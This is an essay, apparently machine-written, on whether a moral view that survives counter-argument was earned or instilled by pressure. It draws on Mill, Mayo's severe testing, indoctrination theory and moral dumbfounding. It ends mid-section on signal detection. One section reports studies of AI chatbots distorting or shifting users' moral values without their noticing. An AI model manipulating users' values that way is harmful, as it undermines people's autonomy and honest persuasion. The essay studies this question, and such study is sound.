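# Robustness to counter-argument as a test of whether a moral update was earned

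## Earned and unearned changes of moral view

Robustness to counter-argument is a proposed test of whether a change of moral view was earned. People sometimes revise their ideas of right and wrong because they have learned something, and sometimes because of persistent pressure from a parent, a preacher, a movement or a machine. To find out which happened, someone can make the strongest possible case against the new view and see whether the person still holds it. The difficulty of telling the two apart is clearest when two people agree.

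Suppose that Ruth and Martin both ate meat for thirty years and both now think it wrong. Ruth changed her mind after seeing a neighbour's pig farm, reading a few books and having a long quarrel with her brother. During the quarrel, she noticed that her justification for disregarding animals, that they cannot reason, would also justify disregarding newborn babies. Martin changed his mind at a retreat where the leader praised him when he spoke of meat with disgust, went cold when he did not, kept him short of sleep and steered him away from his old friends. A year later, they express the same view in nearly the same words. Both are sincere, and each would say that they had finally seen something they used to miss.

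A *moral update* is a change in what a person or group holds to be right, wrong or valuable. An *earned update*, such as Ruth's, comes from responding to good reasons or relevant experience. An *unearned update* is explained by something other than good reasons. Martin's came from manipulation, but the cause can also be deference to an authority, or drift, as when someone moves to a new city and gradually adopts the opinions common there. The *teacher* is the person, institution or AI that influences the view, and the *learner* is the person or group whose view changes.

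Whether an update was earned is a separate question from whether it is correct. Ruth may have responded to good reasons and still be wrong about meat, because she never heard a better reason on the other side, and the retreat leader may have bullied Martin into a view that is true. Calling an update unearned also does not imply that the teacher did anything wrong. A small child who adopts her parents' horror of cruelty simply because she trusts them has an unearned update, but few people would wish she lacked it. Most real updates come partly from argument and partly from a wish to please.

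An update need not be a reversal, either. Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, distinguished replacing one value with another, adding a value while keeping the old ones, and refining a value already held. For example, someone who took honesty to forbid only false statements may later decide that it also forbids misleading true ones. Ammann set aside "pretend" change, in which a person acts against their values because someone is pointing a gun at them. Martin might have begun by pretending, eating lentils to avoid arguments, but by the end of the year his change was sincere.

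An *objection*, or *counter-argument*, is a reason that someone offers against a view or against a person's grounds for holding it. Ruth's brother offers one when he points out that babies will grow up to reason and pigs will not. Social pressure, such as a threat to stay away at Christmas, may give her a reason to keep quiet or eat the ham, but it has no bearing on whether eating ham is wrong. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten things Irving might do after failing to reason Tonya out of a plan. He might convince her that her friends will scorn her, nag her endlessly, or let her see that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship. Tonya learns nothing about the merits of the plan from any of these.

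In practice, argument and pressure often occur together. "How can you defend that?" may be both a real objection and a threat. Strong feeling is not a sure sign of pressure either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if someone's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation. The distinction between argument and pressure still matters for any test that relies on challenge, because a learner's response to a month of ridicule shows something about how well she resists pressure, but not how she would respond to an objection.

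### Why the new view cannot settle the matter

Ruth and Martin believe the same thing, so an observer can't tell them apart by their beliefs alone. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) discusses an extreme case of this, devised by the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which covert psychological manipulation turns a woman named Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Beth and Manson would now give the same reply to any objection, because they have the same values and differ only in their pasts.

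Talbert uses the case to argue about blame. Some philosophers think that a person who is not responsible for having certain values is not fully responsible for acting on them. Talbert disagrees. He argues that if Beth now maliciously injured someone, her act would show real ill will, and her victim could reasonably blame her for it however she came by her character. He may well be right, but we can blame Beth for acting on her values and still ask whether reasons led her to them. To find out, we would have to look at her history.

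Martin and Ruth both stand by their new views on reflection, but that doesn't settle whether either change was earned, because a moral update also changes the values the learner uses to judge it. The same problem arises with large decisions. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, gives the example of a person who is wondering whether to have a child and expects parenthood to change what they value. They must decide whether to choose by their current values or by the ones they would have afterwards. Neither set of values helps an observer distinguish Ruth's case from Martin's, since both changes are mistakes by the standard they both held before and improvements by the one they both hold now.

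An observer does no better by relying on her own moral opinions. She will tend to count both updates as earned if she is a vegetarian and neither if she is not. She would also have little need for a test if she were certain enough of the right answer to judge other people's updates by it.

One possible answer is that people's deepest values never change, and apparent moral updates are only discoveries about how to serve them. In Ammann's example, someone wants a yellow box because he thinks there are chocolates in it, and loses interest when he learns that it is empty. If all moral updates were like that, the fixed values would provide a neutral standard for judging them. Ruth, for example, would always have cared about suffering and would only have learned where some of it was.

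Many updates surely are like that. Ammann doubts that all of them can be, because people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never imagined, let alone evaluated. Insisting that a person already had a hidden stance on every such situation assumes that she had a complete model of the world from the start, which is a lot to assume. Appealing to hidden stances would not help much with Martin anyway, since he also says that he always cared about suffering.

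### Three people who came to love jazz

The remaining option is to judge a change of values by how it came about, as Ammann does when she calls such changes legitimate or illegitimate. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. Her three examples all end in a love of jazz, so that moral opinions about the outcome don't affect how readers judge the process.

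Daniel finds jazz so boring that he falls asleep at a concert a friend has taken him to. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles at first, but eventually hears what his friend hears. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it. The cult coercively persuades its members using psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs. On this account, the two cases differ in how far each person determined the process for themselves and remained able to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have gone home at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first few meetings freely, but the cult's methods then exploited her psychology and wore down her ability to change course.

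The philosopher Agnes Callard, on whom Ammann draws, argues that people can rationally pursue a value they only half grasp, and so guide themselves towards it. If she is right, Daniel's inkling matters, because a learner can play a part in acquiring a new standard without already holding it.

In another case, Finley starts with no opinion about jazz. An online platform's recommender system, the software that selects what each user sees, keeps showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to learn anything, the company's revenue shaped the software more than concern for its users' growth did, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. Ammann classes the case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She also concedes that self-determination does not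 explain everything about legitimate change. She offers the account as a starting point and wants to try it on parenting and education. Those cases are difficult for the account because children direct very little of their own upbringing but often learn from it.

Self-determination is also an imperfect test of whether a moral update was earned, because it concerns who directed the change, while earning an update depends on what the learner was responding to. A man may freely choose to read nothing but one party's pamphlets and end up with a view that no good reason supports, so his update is self-determined but unearned. A woman who happens to see a terrible accident may learn something about suffering from it, and her update is earned even though she never chose the experience. Self-determination is probably still some indication that an update was earned, because teachers who have good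 reasons for their views seldom need to coerce their students. But an outsider would have to know a great deal about Finley's few weeks to apply the standard, and Finley may not know enough either.

### Sorting learning from distortion in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) nonetheless tried to make this kind of distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They wanted to know how often the assistant led people into false beliefs, inauthentic value judgments or actions at odds with their own values. A language model coded the conversations using written rules.

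For value judgments, the coder first rates the potential for distortion, from none to severe, by how far the user hands moral judgment over to the AI. If the potential is at least moderate, the coder then decides whether distortion occurred. A "yes" requires concrete evidence in the transcript that the user took on a value or moral stance from the AI and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. "You convinced me, but I realise now that I don't believe it" would qualify. The coder enters "unknown", the default, when the evidence is unclear.

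The rules exempt what Sharma and colleagues call "genuine moral learning", in which the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents their values. They also exempt the correction of a factual mistake on which a moral view rested. Signs of legitimate development include pushing back along the way, feeling clarity or relief, and speaking of having decided rather than of having been convinced. Signs of distortion include a grudging "I guess you're right" that the user later takes back, and a sense of having been talked into something.

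The coder found no case of actual value distortion in the 1.5 million conversations, compared with rates of 0.048 per cent for distorted beliefs about reality and 0.018 per cent for distorted actions. Sharma and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that value distortion doesn't happen. Their method picks up regret only if the user voices it in the same conversation, and people may not notice for years that they have lost hold of their values.

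Even complete data would not solve the problem, because the rules can detect manipulation only after it has worn off. Suppose Martin's teacher had been a chatbot. Martin feels clarity and relief, says that he has decided, and holds a new view that fits a concern for animals he has had since childhood. Under these rules he appears to have learned something, and without regret he can never count as a case of distortion. The rules may also err in the other direction. Suppose Ruth had talked the matter over with a chatbot, and her colleagues then teased her until she came back to complain that it had talked her into vegetarianism. A coder would have grounds for a "yes", although the teasing gave her no reason to think she had been wrong.

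Much therefore depends on the coder, who must judge whether the user integrated the view "thoughtfully" and whether it fits deeper values that the transcript may never reveal. The coder does not have to judge whether the AI's arguments were good, except where they involve a plain factual error. The transcript also cannot show what the AI left out. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) examines one such case, called *rational manipulation*, in which a speaker argues for a conclusion he sincerely believes is true and justified but withholds accurate information that his listener might have thought relevant. The listener can still question every step and decide for herself, and the transcript will look like an excellent example of moral learning.

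These rules suit their original purpose, which was to avoid treating every change of mind as a distortion. But they rely too heavily on what learners report about themselves to be a good way of identifying earned updates.

### When the teacher is an AI

Human teachers raise the same difficulty, but mostly for one family, school or congregation at a time. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users in 2025 for ChatGPT alone. In the conversations where they found at least moderate potential for value distortion, users nearly always sought the AI's moral verdicts and seldom pushed back. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with such potential received more approval than average.

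Learners may not notice the influence, either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likable and convincing. The scale of the influence also removes an ordinary safeguard. Martin's old friends, who never went on the retreat, could have told him that he had changed. But if one system advises Martin, his friends and the people who write what they all read, it may have taught everyone around him too.

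The survival test exposes a moral update to sustained challenge, including the strongest case that anyone can make against it. If the learner still holds the view afterwards, that counts as evidence that the update was earned. The test rests on the idea that a view with good reasons behind it should be defensible. It uses present evidence because the learner seldom has records of how they came by the view, and the teacher may control those records.

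## Why surviving objections should count as evidence

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for relying only on opinions that have withstood criticism. He wanted to stop governments and public opinion from silencing dissenters, not to examine how people form their views, but his reasons for protecting critics are also reasons to count an opinion's survival as evidence for it.

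Mill starts from the premise that everyone is fallible, however certain they feel. He observes that people admit this in general, but seldom about any opinion they are sure of. When they distrust their own judgment, they rely on the agreement of their party, church or class, even though the same causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. Wisdom and good intentions don't prevent error either. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill greatly admired, persecuted the Christians out of a sense of duty.

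His next premise is that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience alone is not enough, because someone has to work out what it shows. Ruth's brother could have walked through the same pig sheds and concluded only that the neighbour needed bigger pens.

Mill adds that facts and arguments can correct a mistake only if they reach the person making it. If a law or a hostile public keeps the decisive objection from Ruth, she will go on being wrong. He concludes that people may rely on an opinion when others have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed. He writes that "complete liberty of contradicting and disproving our opinion" is the condition that justifies acting on it. Even Newton's physics, he argues, would deserve less confidence if nobody were free to question it.

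Joshi argues in *The Censor's Burden* that the opportunity to object must continue after a debate ends. The philosopher David Lewis had imagined an inquisitor who takes Mill at his word, debates the heretics with an open mind, remains unconvinced, and then burns them. Joshi replies that even if the inquisitor was justified on the day of the burning, his justification would decay, because new evidence might turn up that nobody dared to share, and few people would look for evidence they could not publish. If censors had protected Newton from criticism since 1859, we might never have had Einstein's general theory of relativity, and we would have less reason to trust Newton than Mill's contemporaries had. Ruth's quarrel with her brother is limited in the same way, since it tested her view only against the objections he could think of at the time.

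### What Mill did not claim

Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, points out that Mill does not regard free discussion as sufficient for knowledge. A society can argue freely for any length of time and still hold many false beliefs. For Mill, knowledge requires a true belief whose holder can connect it to its grounds and meet objections to it.

Macleod also finds that Mill sometimes claims knowledge is impossible without free discussion and sometimes claims only that discussion makes knowledge more likely. Macleod leaves open which was Mill's main claim. If knowledge is impossible without discussion, a child who learned a horror of cruelty from her parents does not know that cruelty is wrong until she has heard somebody defend it, which is hard to believe. The weaker claim is more plausible, and it is all that the survival test needs. On that reading,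 an unchallenged view may be sound, but its holder lacks one kind of evidence for it.

Mill also conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it. He thought the benefit went mainly to calmer bystanders. This concession is more awkward for the survival test, because the test examines the learner, who is often a partisan and may hold out for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments. Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who really believe them, but a sincere opponent can still be easy to ignore.

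### When survival would have been difficult

An opinion may stand unrefuted only because nobody has seriously attacked it. The philosopher of science Karl Popper therefore held that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute it. In *Science as Falsification*, he gave the example of a Marxist who could find support for his interpretation of history on every page of the newspaper. The Marxist would have found support whatever the news was, so it was not evidence that he was right.

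Alan Musgrave, a follower of Karl Popper, held that it is reasonable to believe the hypothesis that has best survived serious criticism. In *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Mayo objected that a hypothesis can survive better than its rivals without having been tested much. The first explanation proposed for a phenomenon would qualify simply because it had no rivals. She argues that survival is evidence for a claim only if the claim would have had great difficulty surviving had it been false. Popper had asked testers to try sincerely to overthrow a theory, but admitted that sincerity could not be formalized. Mayo instead asks how probable it is that a test would have exposed a mistake if there was one, and she calls the test *severe* if that probability is very high.

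A claim can pass a test that it would have passed even if it were false. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) describes a medical scandal at Duke University, where more than 100 patients signed up for trials that promised each of them a tailored cancer treatment. The trials relied on a model meant to predict how patients would respond to different kinds of chemotherapy. The usual way to check such a model is to hold back some of the data and see whether the model predicts it. But a student reported that the developers had kept only the samples that fitted the model best and had removed over half of the originals. When researchers at another cancer centre repeated the work and kept the test data separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

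The survival test checks whether Ruth's update was earned. The objector attacks her view about meat, but the observer wants to know where that view came from. So the challenge is severe only if Ruth would probably have given way had her view been a product of pressure. If her brother is a mild man who changes the subject after ten minutes, almost anybody could hold out against him.

### Survival as a likelihood ratio

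A simple calculation makes this more precise. It treats every update as either earned or unearned, although most real ones are a mixture. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that a view survives if the update was earned, divided by the probability that it survives if the update was unearned:

likelihood ratio = P(survives | earned) ÷ P(survives | unearned)

The vertical bar means "given that". Multiplying this ratio by the pre-test odds that the update was earned gives the odds after the view has survived.

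Suppose 100 people have changed their moral views, and an observer who knows nothing about how they did so thinks that half of the updates were probably earned. Suppose also that 80 per cent of earned views survive a certain challenge and 40 per cent of unearned ones do. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with others. Of the 50 earned views, 40 survive, and of the 50 unearned views, 20 survive, so 40 of the 60 surviving views were earned. Because earned views are twice as likely to survive, survival doubles the odds that a view was earned from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.67.

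Passing this challenge is only weak evidence that a view was earned, even though most unearned views fail it. A third of the people who passed had not earned their updates, so passing raises the probability that a view was earned from 0.5 to about 0.67, a likelihood ratio of 2. Mayo quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who called a ratio of 4 weak evidence and one above 22 at least moderately strong. Failing is more informative with these numbers, because only 10 of the 40 people who gave way had earned their views, which lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.25.

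The result also depends on the observer's prior. If she knows that the learner has just come back from a retreat like Martin's, she might put the prior at 0.2. Survival then raises the probability only to 0.33, so she should still think the update was more likely unearned than earned.

Making the challenge fairer to people with good reasons would raise the ratio from 2 to 2.5 at most, if 40 per cent of unearned views still survived. The ratio depends far more on the share of unearned views that survive. The table varies that share while keeping the prior at 0.5 and the survival rate of earned views at 80 per cent.

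| Unearned views that survive | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a surviving view was earned |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.47 |

Suppose 80 per cent of earned moral updates survive objections. If unearned updates survive at the same rate, the test is useless, and if they survive more often, survival counts slightly against the learner. A teacher can raise the survival rate of unearned updates by preparing learners for the objections in advance, without giving them any better reasons.

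Mill describes unearned beliefs in two opposite ways. He wrote that beliefs without real conviction behind them tend to collapse at "the slightest semblance of an argument", which would put unearned views near the top of the table. A few lines later he described a prejudice as a belief "independent of, and proof against, argument", which would put unearned views near the bottom. Most of us have met people of both kinds, so the test's value depends on how common each kind is among the learners in question, and we can't tell that from Mill's argument.

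The mixture also affects whether repeating the challenge helps. If each round were a fresh trial with the same odds, 51 per cent of earned views and only 6 per cent of unearned ones would survive three rounds, a ratio of 8. But suppose the 40 per cent who survive with unearned views are people who never change their minds. They will survive the later rounds too, while people with earned views keep dropping out, so after three rounds the ratio will have fallen to about 1.3 and repeating the challenge will have weakened the evidence.

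Mayo herself thinks that a likelihood ratio is not enough to show that a test was severe. One of her reasons draws on an example of Royall's, in which someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. That card is 52 times as probable if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds as it is if the pack is normal, so the ratio strongly favours a trick pack. But any other card would have favoured a different trick pack just as strongly, so an observer who can make up the hypothesis after seeing the result can always find one that fits.

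The survival test avoids this trap only if the observer decides beforehand what she is comparing and what would count as giving way. Otherwise, an admirer can count Ruth's update as earned whatever she does. If she stands firm, he can say that she has seen the truth, and if she wavers, he can say that only someone who had thought for herself would be so open-minded. Even when the observer has fixed the terms, Mayo's requirement is a reason to look at the 40 per cent as well as the ratio, because a challenge that so many unearned views survive is not a severe test.

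### A true view, a justified holder and an earned change

If Ruth still believes that eating meat is wrong after a year of hard argument, an observer might conclude that she is right, that she is justified in her belief, or that she originally changed her mind for good reasons. Any one of these conclusions can be correct when the other two are not, though they are easy to confuse.

If eating meat is wrong, Martin's view on the last day of his retreat is true. But his update is unearned, and he is not justified in his view either, because he can say nothing for it except that meat disgusts him. Mill called truth held in this way "but one superstition the more".

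Three years later, Martin has left the group and read the books that Ruth read. He understands the arguments and would give up his view if they failed. His view is now justified, but the change is still unearned because it happened before he had any of these reasons. Suppose eating meat is permissible, for some reason nobody has thought of yet. Then his view is justified, but it is false and did not come from an earned update.

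Clara came to think it wrong to give money to children who beg, after an apparently careful newspaper investigation reported that gangs took the money and kept the children out of school. That was a good reason to change her mind. Later the newspaper discovered that its reporter had made the story up. Clara read the retraction but kept her new view anyway. Her update was earned, but she is no longer justified in holding the view. If the money was really buying the children's dinner, the view was false all along.

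Surviving objections bears differently on each conclusion. It is most closely connected with justification, at least when the learner survives by answering the objections, because Mill thought that being able to answer them was part of knowing something. Joshi reports a reading of Mill by Nishi Shah on which a person is justified only while she remains open to new evidence. On that reading, if Clara held out against every objector, she would seem less justified, because it would suggest that she was not open to new evidence.

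Whether surviving objections supports the truth of the view depends on how good the objectors are. As Mayo argued against Musgrave, results that fit a hypothesis may fit equally well with a rival nobody has thought of. Newton's physics passed two centuries of tests before Einstein produced a better theory. Ruth's opponents may likewise have all missed a consideration that would show she is wrong.

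Concluding that the change was earned requires an inference about the past, which later learning can make unreliable. Martin, three years on, would meet every objection honestly and well. A tester could rightly take this as evidence that his view is justified, but not that he earned the update. The 40 per cent in the calculation includes people like him. We therefore can't use the ratio of 2 for the claim that an update was earned to infer the ratio for the claim that the view is true.

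### What a moral view can fail against

A sceptic may doubt that ethics has anything like the severe tests of science. Biologists once held that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. Mayo recounts how researchers studying kuru, a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of New Guinea, and related illnesses then found an agent that seemed to consist of protein alone. Boiling and ultraviolet light, which kill viruses and bacteria, did not destroy it, but substances that attack proteins did, so biologists had to give up the rule. No laboratory could produce a result like that against the claim that eating meat is wrong. If no observation can count against moral claims, perhaps they survive objections only because their defenders argue well.

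One answer is that claims can fail in other ways. Macleod reads Mill as holding that claims about what we have reason to do can be true or false, and are open to evidence and argument. Mill thought that people have to weigh conflicting reasons on moral questions, and that most of the work of defending an opinion is dealing with whatever seems to favour its rivals. At least four kinds of objection can defeat a moral view, though some can prove more than others.

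Ethics comes closest to experimental science when someone objects that a view rests on a false factual premise. Clara's view depended on where the money went, which somebody could check. If Ruth's view depends on people being able to live healthily without meat, a medical study could count against it. But this works only for views that depend on such facts, and a learner may turn out to have other grounds for a view after its factual premise is shown to be false.

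Ruth gave up her old view when she saw that it was inconsistent, because her excuse for disregarding pigs also covered babies. She had to change something, but she could also have restored consistency by caring less about babies. Scientists face a similar problem, which the physicist Pierre Duhem described. When a prediction fails, they learn that the theory or an assumption behind the prediction is wrong, but not which. Mayo argues that scientists can often find the mistake by checking the parts separately. Ruth, however, can check her conviction about babies only against her other convictions.

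Unwelcome implications raise a similar problem for the learner. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, Ruth may have to accept that killing them painlessly is fine, or that people ought to stop foxes from eating rabbits. Either implication is an objection only if she finds it harder to accept than giving up her view, and a moral update can change which of the two is harder. After his retreat, Martin might readily accept that people should stop the foxes, a conclusion he would once have treated as proof that something had gone wrong.

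We learn about overlooked interests when the people who have them speak up. Mill thought that the minority opinion on a great practical question generally represents "the neglected interests", the people in danger of getting less than their share. A family that herds goats on land where no crops will grow could tell Ruth that her rule would take away their only food. She may never have considered this, and the family is in a good position to know it. But they cannot settle for her the further moral question of how much it should weigh against the goats' interests.

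Moral views can therefore fail tests, contrary to what the sceptic claims, but he can still deny that a mistaken view would probably fail them. Two people may have their facts right, avoid contradicting themselves, listen to everyone affected and accept whatever follows from their principles, and still disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. Both views would survive, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use survival as evidence that a moral view is true.

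Someone who wants to know whether a moral update was earned could measure how often unearned views survive objections, because that rate is a fact about people. An experimenter could change some volunteers' views on eating meat with good arguments and others' with praise and repetition, have the same objector challenge both groups, and count how many in each gave up their new view. She would have to judge which arguments were good, but she would not have to decide who was right about eating meat.

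## Three meanings of surviving a counter-argument

A tester who counts how many views survive a counter-argument has to define survival. Suppose three nurses have each come to think it wrong to hide a terminal diagnosis from a patient. A retired colleague tells them that patients who hear the truth lose hope and die sooner. She has misremembered an article, so her objection is unsound, but the nurses don't know that.

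Joan has no answer to the counter-argument and does not change her mind. Even the best medical study would not change it. Her view survives only in the sense that she still holds it, which we can call *persistence*.

Victor has an excellent answer to the counter-argument. He says doctors are most candid with their sickest patients, who would have died sooner whatever anyone told them. A month later he drops his view because a consultant he admires laughed at it. Sound objections have never moved him, since he can always find something to say against them. He has the *ability to answer*, but his view does not persist, and no good reason would have changed it.

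Leila cannot answer the colleague's unsound objection, so she believes the colleague and gives up the view at once. She would also have yielded to a sound objection, but she has not met one. People sometimes say a view has survived when no good reason has defeated it, although one could have. We can call Leila's readiness to yield to sound objections *responsiveness*. It still sounds odd to say that her view survived, and most people would also require that she still hold it. A tester would like to find *discrimination*, the ability to yield to sound objections and reject unsound ones. Leila has only the first half of this ability, because she yields to unsound objections as well.

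### Persistence and certainty

Persistence is the easiest of these to observe, because the tester only has to ask what the learner thinks before and after the challenge. But the challenge can itself make the learner more certain of the view. Tormala and Petty (2002), in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger*, ran several experiments in which people faced a persuasive attack on an attitude they held. People who resisted could become more certain of the attitude, but only if they noticed that they had resisted and believed the attack was strong. If they believed it was weak, their certainty stayed the same. The extra certainty also affected how people resisted later attacks and how closely their intentions matched their attitudes.

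These people seem to have applied Mill's argument to themselves, treating their own resistance as evidence that they were right. That reasoning has some merit. The effect appears mainly in people who think carefully about the message, and when the message comes from an expert. But the inference is only as good as the person's reason for resisting, and people can misjudge how strong an attack was. Joan might go home believing she had withstood expert medical opinion when she had only ignored a muddled anecdote.

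A survival test recreates the conditions under which certainty rose. The tester tells the learner that she is about to hear the strongest case against her view, then lets her see that she has kept it. If the view came from manipulation, the first round may leave her more certain of it and harder to persuade in the second, so the tester cannot treat the rounds as independent trials.

### People who run out of reasons

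Asking the learner to defend her view seems a more demanding test than asking whether she still holds it. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) described people who kept their view even though they seemed unable to defend it. In its best-known story, Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister, have sex while travelling abroad. They use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people condemned them. An interviewer then rebutted the reasons people gave, pointing out that contraception rules out a disabled child and secrecy rules out a scandal. Some participants ran out of reasons, admitted it, and still condemned Julie and Mark.

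The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*. Many psychologists took it as evidence that moral judgments come from feelings such as disgust, and that people look for reasons only afterwards. If dumbfounding is common, a test of persistence will pass many people who cannot defend their views.

However, McHugh notes that until recently the only evidence was a single study of 30 people, which never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, also disputed what the study showed. They argued that the participants had reasons all along, because many of them did not believe the story's claim that the sex was harmless. A participant who doubts the story has a good reason to disapprove, but she cannot use it in an interview that requires her to accept the story as told. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based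 explanation for moral dumbfounding*, also looked for the explanation in people's reasons.

Royzman and colleagues describe what a real case of dumbfounding would require. Cassie refuses a can of tuna from Bernie, and her only worry is whether the fishing harmed dolphins. If she shared all of Bernie's factual beliefs, trusted his judgment completely, and still refused the can because taking it didn't feel right, she would be truly dumbfounded. An interviewer would have to know far more about a person's beliefs to establish this than a short conversation about Julie and Mark reveals.

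A learner's silence is therefore hard to interpret. She may have no reasons, a reason the questioner has disallowed, or a reason she cannot put into words. A nurse who sat with a man on his last afternoon, as he realised that everyone had been lying to him, may have learned something about deceiving the dying. Her update is earned, but she may still be unable to say anything useful about survival rates.

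### Answers that a teacher supplied

The ability to answer counter-arguments can also mislead a tester in the opposite direction. Philosophers of education have argued since the 1960s about what separates indoctrination from teaching, and several noticed that indoctrinated people may argue very well. Ranalli, in *Indoctrination*, quotes Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, who point out that flagrant indoctrinators often appeal to chains of reasoning. Religious and political instruction of this kind commonly includes standard arguments meant to expose the mistakes behind each heresy. The pupils can then answer certain criticisms, but we would still say that the teacher had indoctrinated them.

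Thomas Green thought the difference lies in what people do with their reasons. According to *The Concept of Indoctrination* (Lang, 1971), Green held that an indoctrinated person uses argument to establish what he already believes rather than to inquire, and is markedly unable to take contrary evidence seriously. Victor would fit this description, at least until the consultant laughed.

In 1967 John White defined indoctrination by the teacher's intention instead. He proposed that indoctrinating someone means trying to make him believe something in such a way that nothing will shake the belief. Another teacher may want a child to believe the same thing only if he sees good grounds for it, and to reject it if he finds that there are none. One objection is that indoctrinators often say, and may even think, that they want their pupils to understand things for themselves. White replied that we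 should watch what happens when a pupil questions a fundamental doctrine. A teacher who wanted the pupil to understand would not put him off with a specious argument. White's indoctrinator may therefore give arguments as well as conclusions, but he gives them to stop the pupil's questions.

White also imagined a teacher on an isolated island who gets a boy to believe that Uranus has seven moons. The boy trusts him completely and is unlikely to come across any astronomy. White counted this as indoctrination. Lopez (2013), in *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education*, disagrees, because the way the boy holds the belief does not protect it from counter-evidence. The teacher has lied to someone who happens to have no way of finding out, and the boy might quickly change his mind if he had an astronomy book.

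Lopez seems right about this, and the same applies to a learner whose moral view has met only weak objections. She may have been responsive the whole time, but her record would look the same if she were as stubborn as Joan.

### Closed minds and credulous ones

Callan and Arena define the result of indoctrination as closed-minded belief. In a passage quoted in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination* (Siegel, 2009), they say that a person believes something closed-mindedly if she is unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons for a contrary belief because she is too emotionally attached to the truth of her own. The belief has become part of how she understands herself, so taking contrary evidence seriously threatens her. *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) adds that the content of the teaching can produce this condition, for example when a doctrine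 warns that anyone who seriously considers the alternatives is wicked or irrational.

Siegel thinks the mark of indoctrination is a *non-evidential style of belief*. A person with an evidential style seeks reasons and bases beliefs on them, and an indoctrinated person does not. His account and Callan and Arena's agree about most fanatics but disagree about students whose teacher has made them credulous and lazy. Siegel imagines teaching this way himself. His students accept whatever he tells them without examining it, but they have no great emotional attachment to any of it and would listen politely to the other side. Callan and Arena would say he has not indoctrinated them, while Siegel is inclined to say he has. He concedes that the dispute is small and that his only argument, that his account makes for a more unified theory of education, does not settle it.

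The dispute matters more for the survival test, because these two kinds of student react to objections in opposite ways. Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, argues that beliefs people hold non-rationally are highly resistant to reassessment, because evidence did not produce them and so counter-evidence has little or no effect. That is plausible for the closed-minded. But Siegel's lazy students never had evidence for their beliefs either, and they might drop them as soon as a confident stranger contradicted them. The same teacher could therefore produce both kinds of unearned belief that Mill described, those that no argument changes and those that people abandon at the first objection.

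Siegel also asks whether giving "due regard" to reasons means paying attention to them or assessing them competently. The philosopher William Hare described an open-minded person as one disposed to revise his position if someone raises sound objections to it, which is close to what we have called responsiveness. Yet Hare allowed that such a person might reason badly, for example by concluding that p is true because p implies q and q is true. This is a fallacy, but Hare would still call him open-minded if he withdrew the argument once someone pointed out the flaw. Siegel concludes that a person can be open-minded and still believe incompetently, and Leila is a good example.

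A tester therefore learns little by asking people whether they are willing to reconsider. Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* describes a man who believes that poor Americans are simply lazy. He is willing to engage with other explanations, but indoctrination has made him systematically oblivious to them. He could honestly tell a tester that he was open to persuasion.

### Discrimination as a number

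Witmer (2023) considers how an observer might judge from someone's reactions whether they think critically about a doctrine. This is easy in a few cases, when the person ends the conversation with moral outrage, turns to insults or deflects the question with a joke. Otherwise, the observer has to follow the debate in detail and see whether the person keeps relying on bad arguments. Witmer expects little data of this sort, because following debates this way takes a lot of work and people are bad at it.

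*Signal detection theory* offers a way to organise that work. Psychologists use it to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from her general readiness to say yes. A radar operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker on the screen will never miss one, but she is no good at her job. To judge her, we need to know how often she reports an aircraft when one is there and how often she does so when the sky is empty. Similarly, to judge a learner we need to know how often she yields to sound objections and how often she yields to unsound ones. The standard measure is called *d-prime*:

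d′ = z(share of sound objections she yields to) − z(share of unsound objections she yields to)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 70 per cent becomes 0.52 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. In this model, each objection strikes the learner as more or less forceful, and she yields when the force passes her threshold. If the forces of sound and unsound objections follow bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two averages. It is 0 if sound and unsound objections strike her as equally forceful on average.

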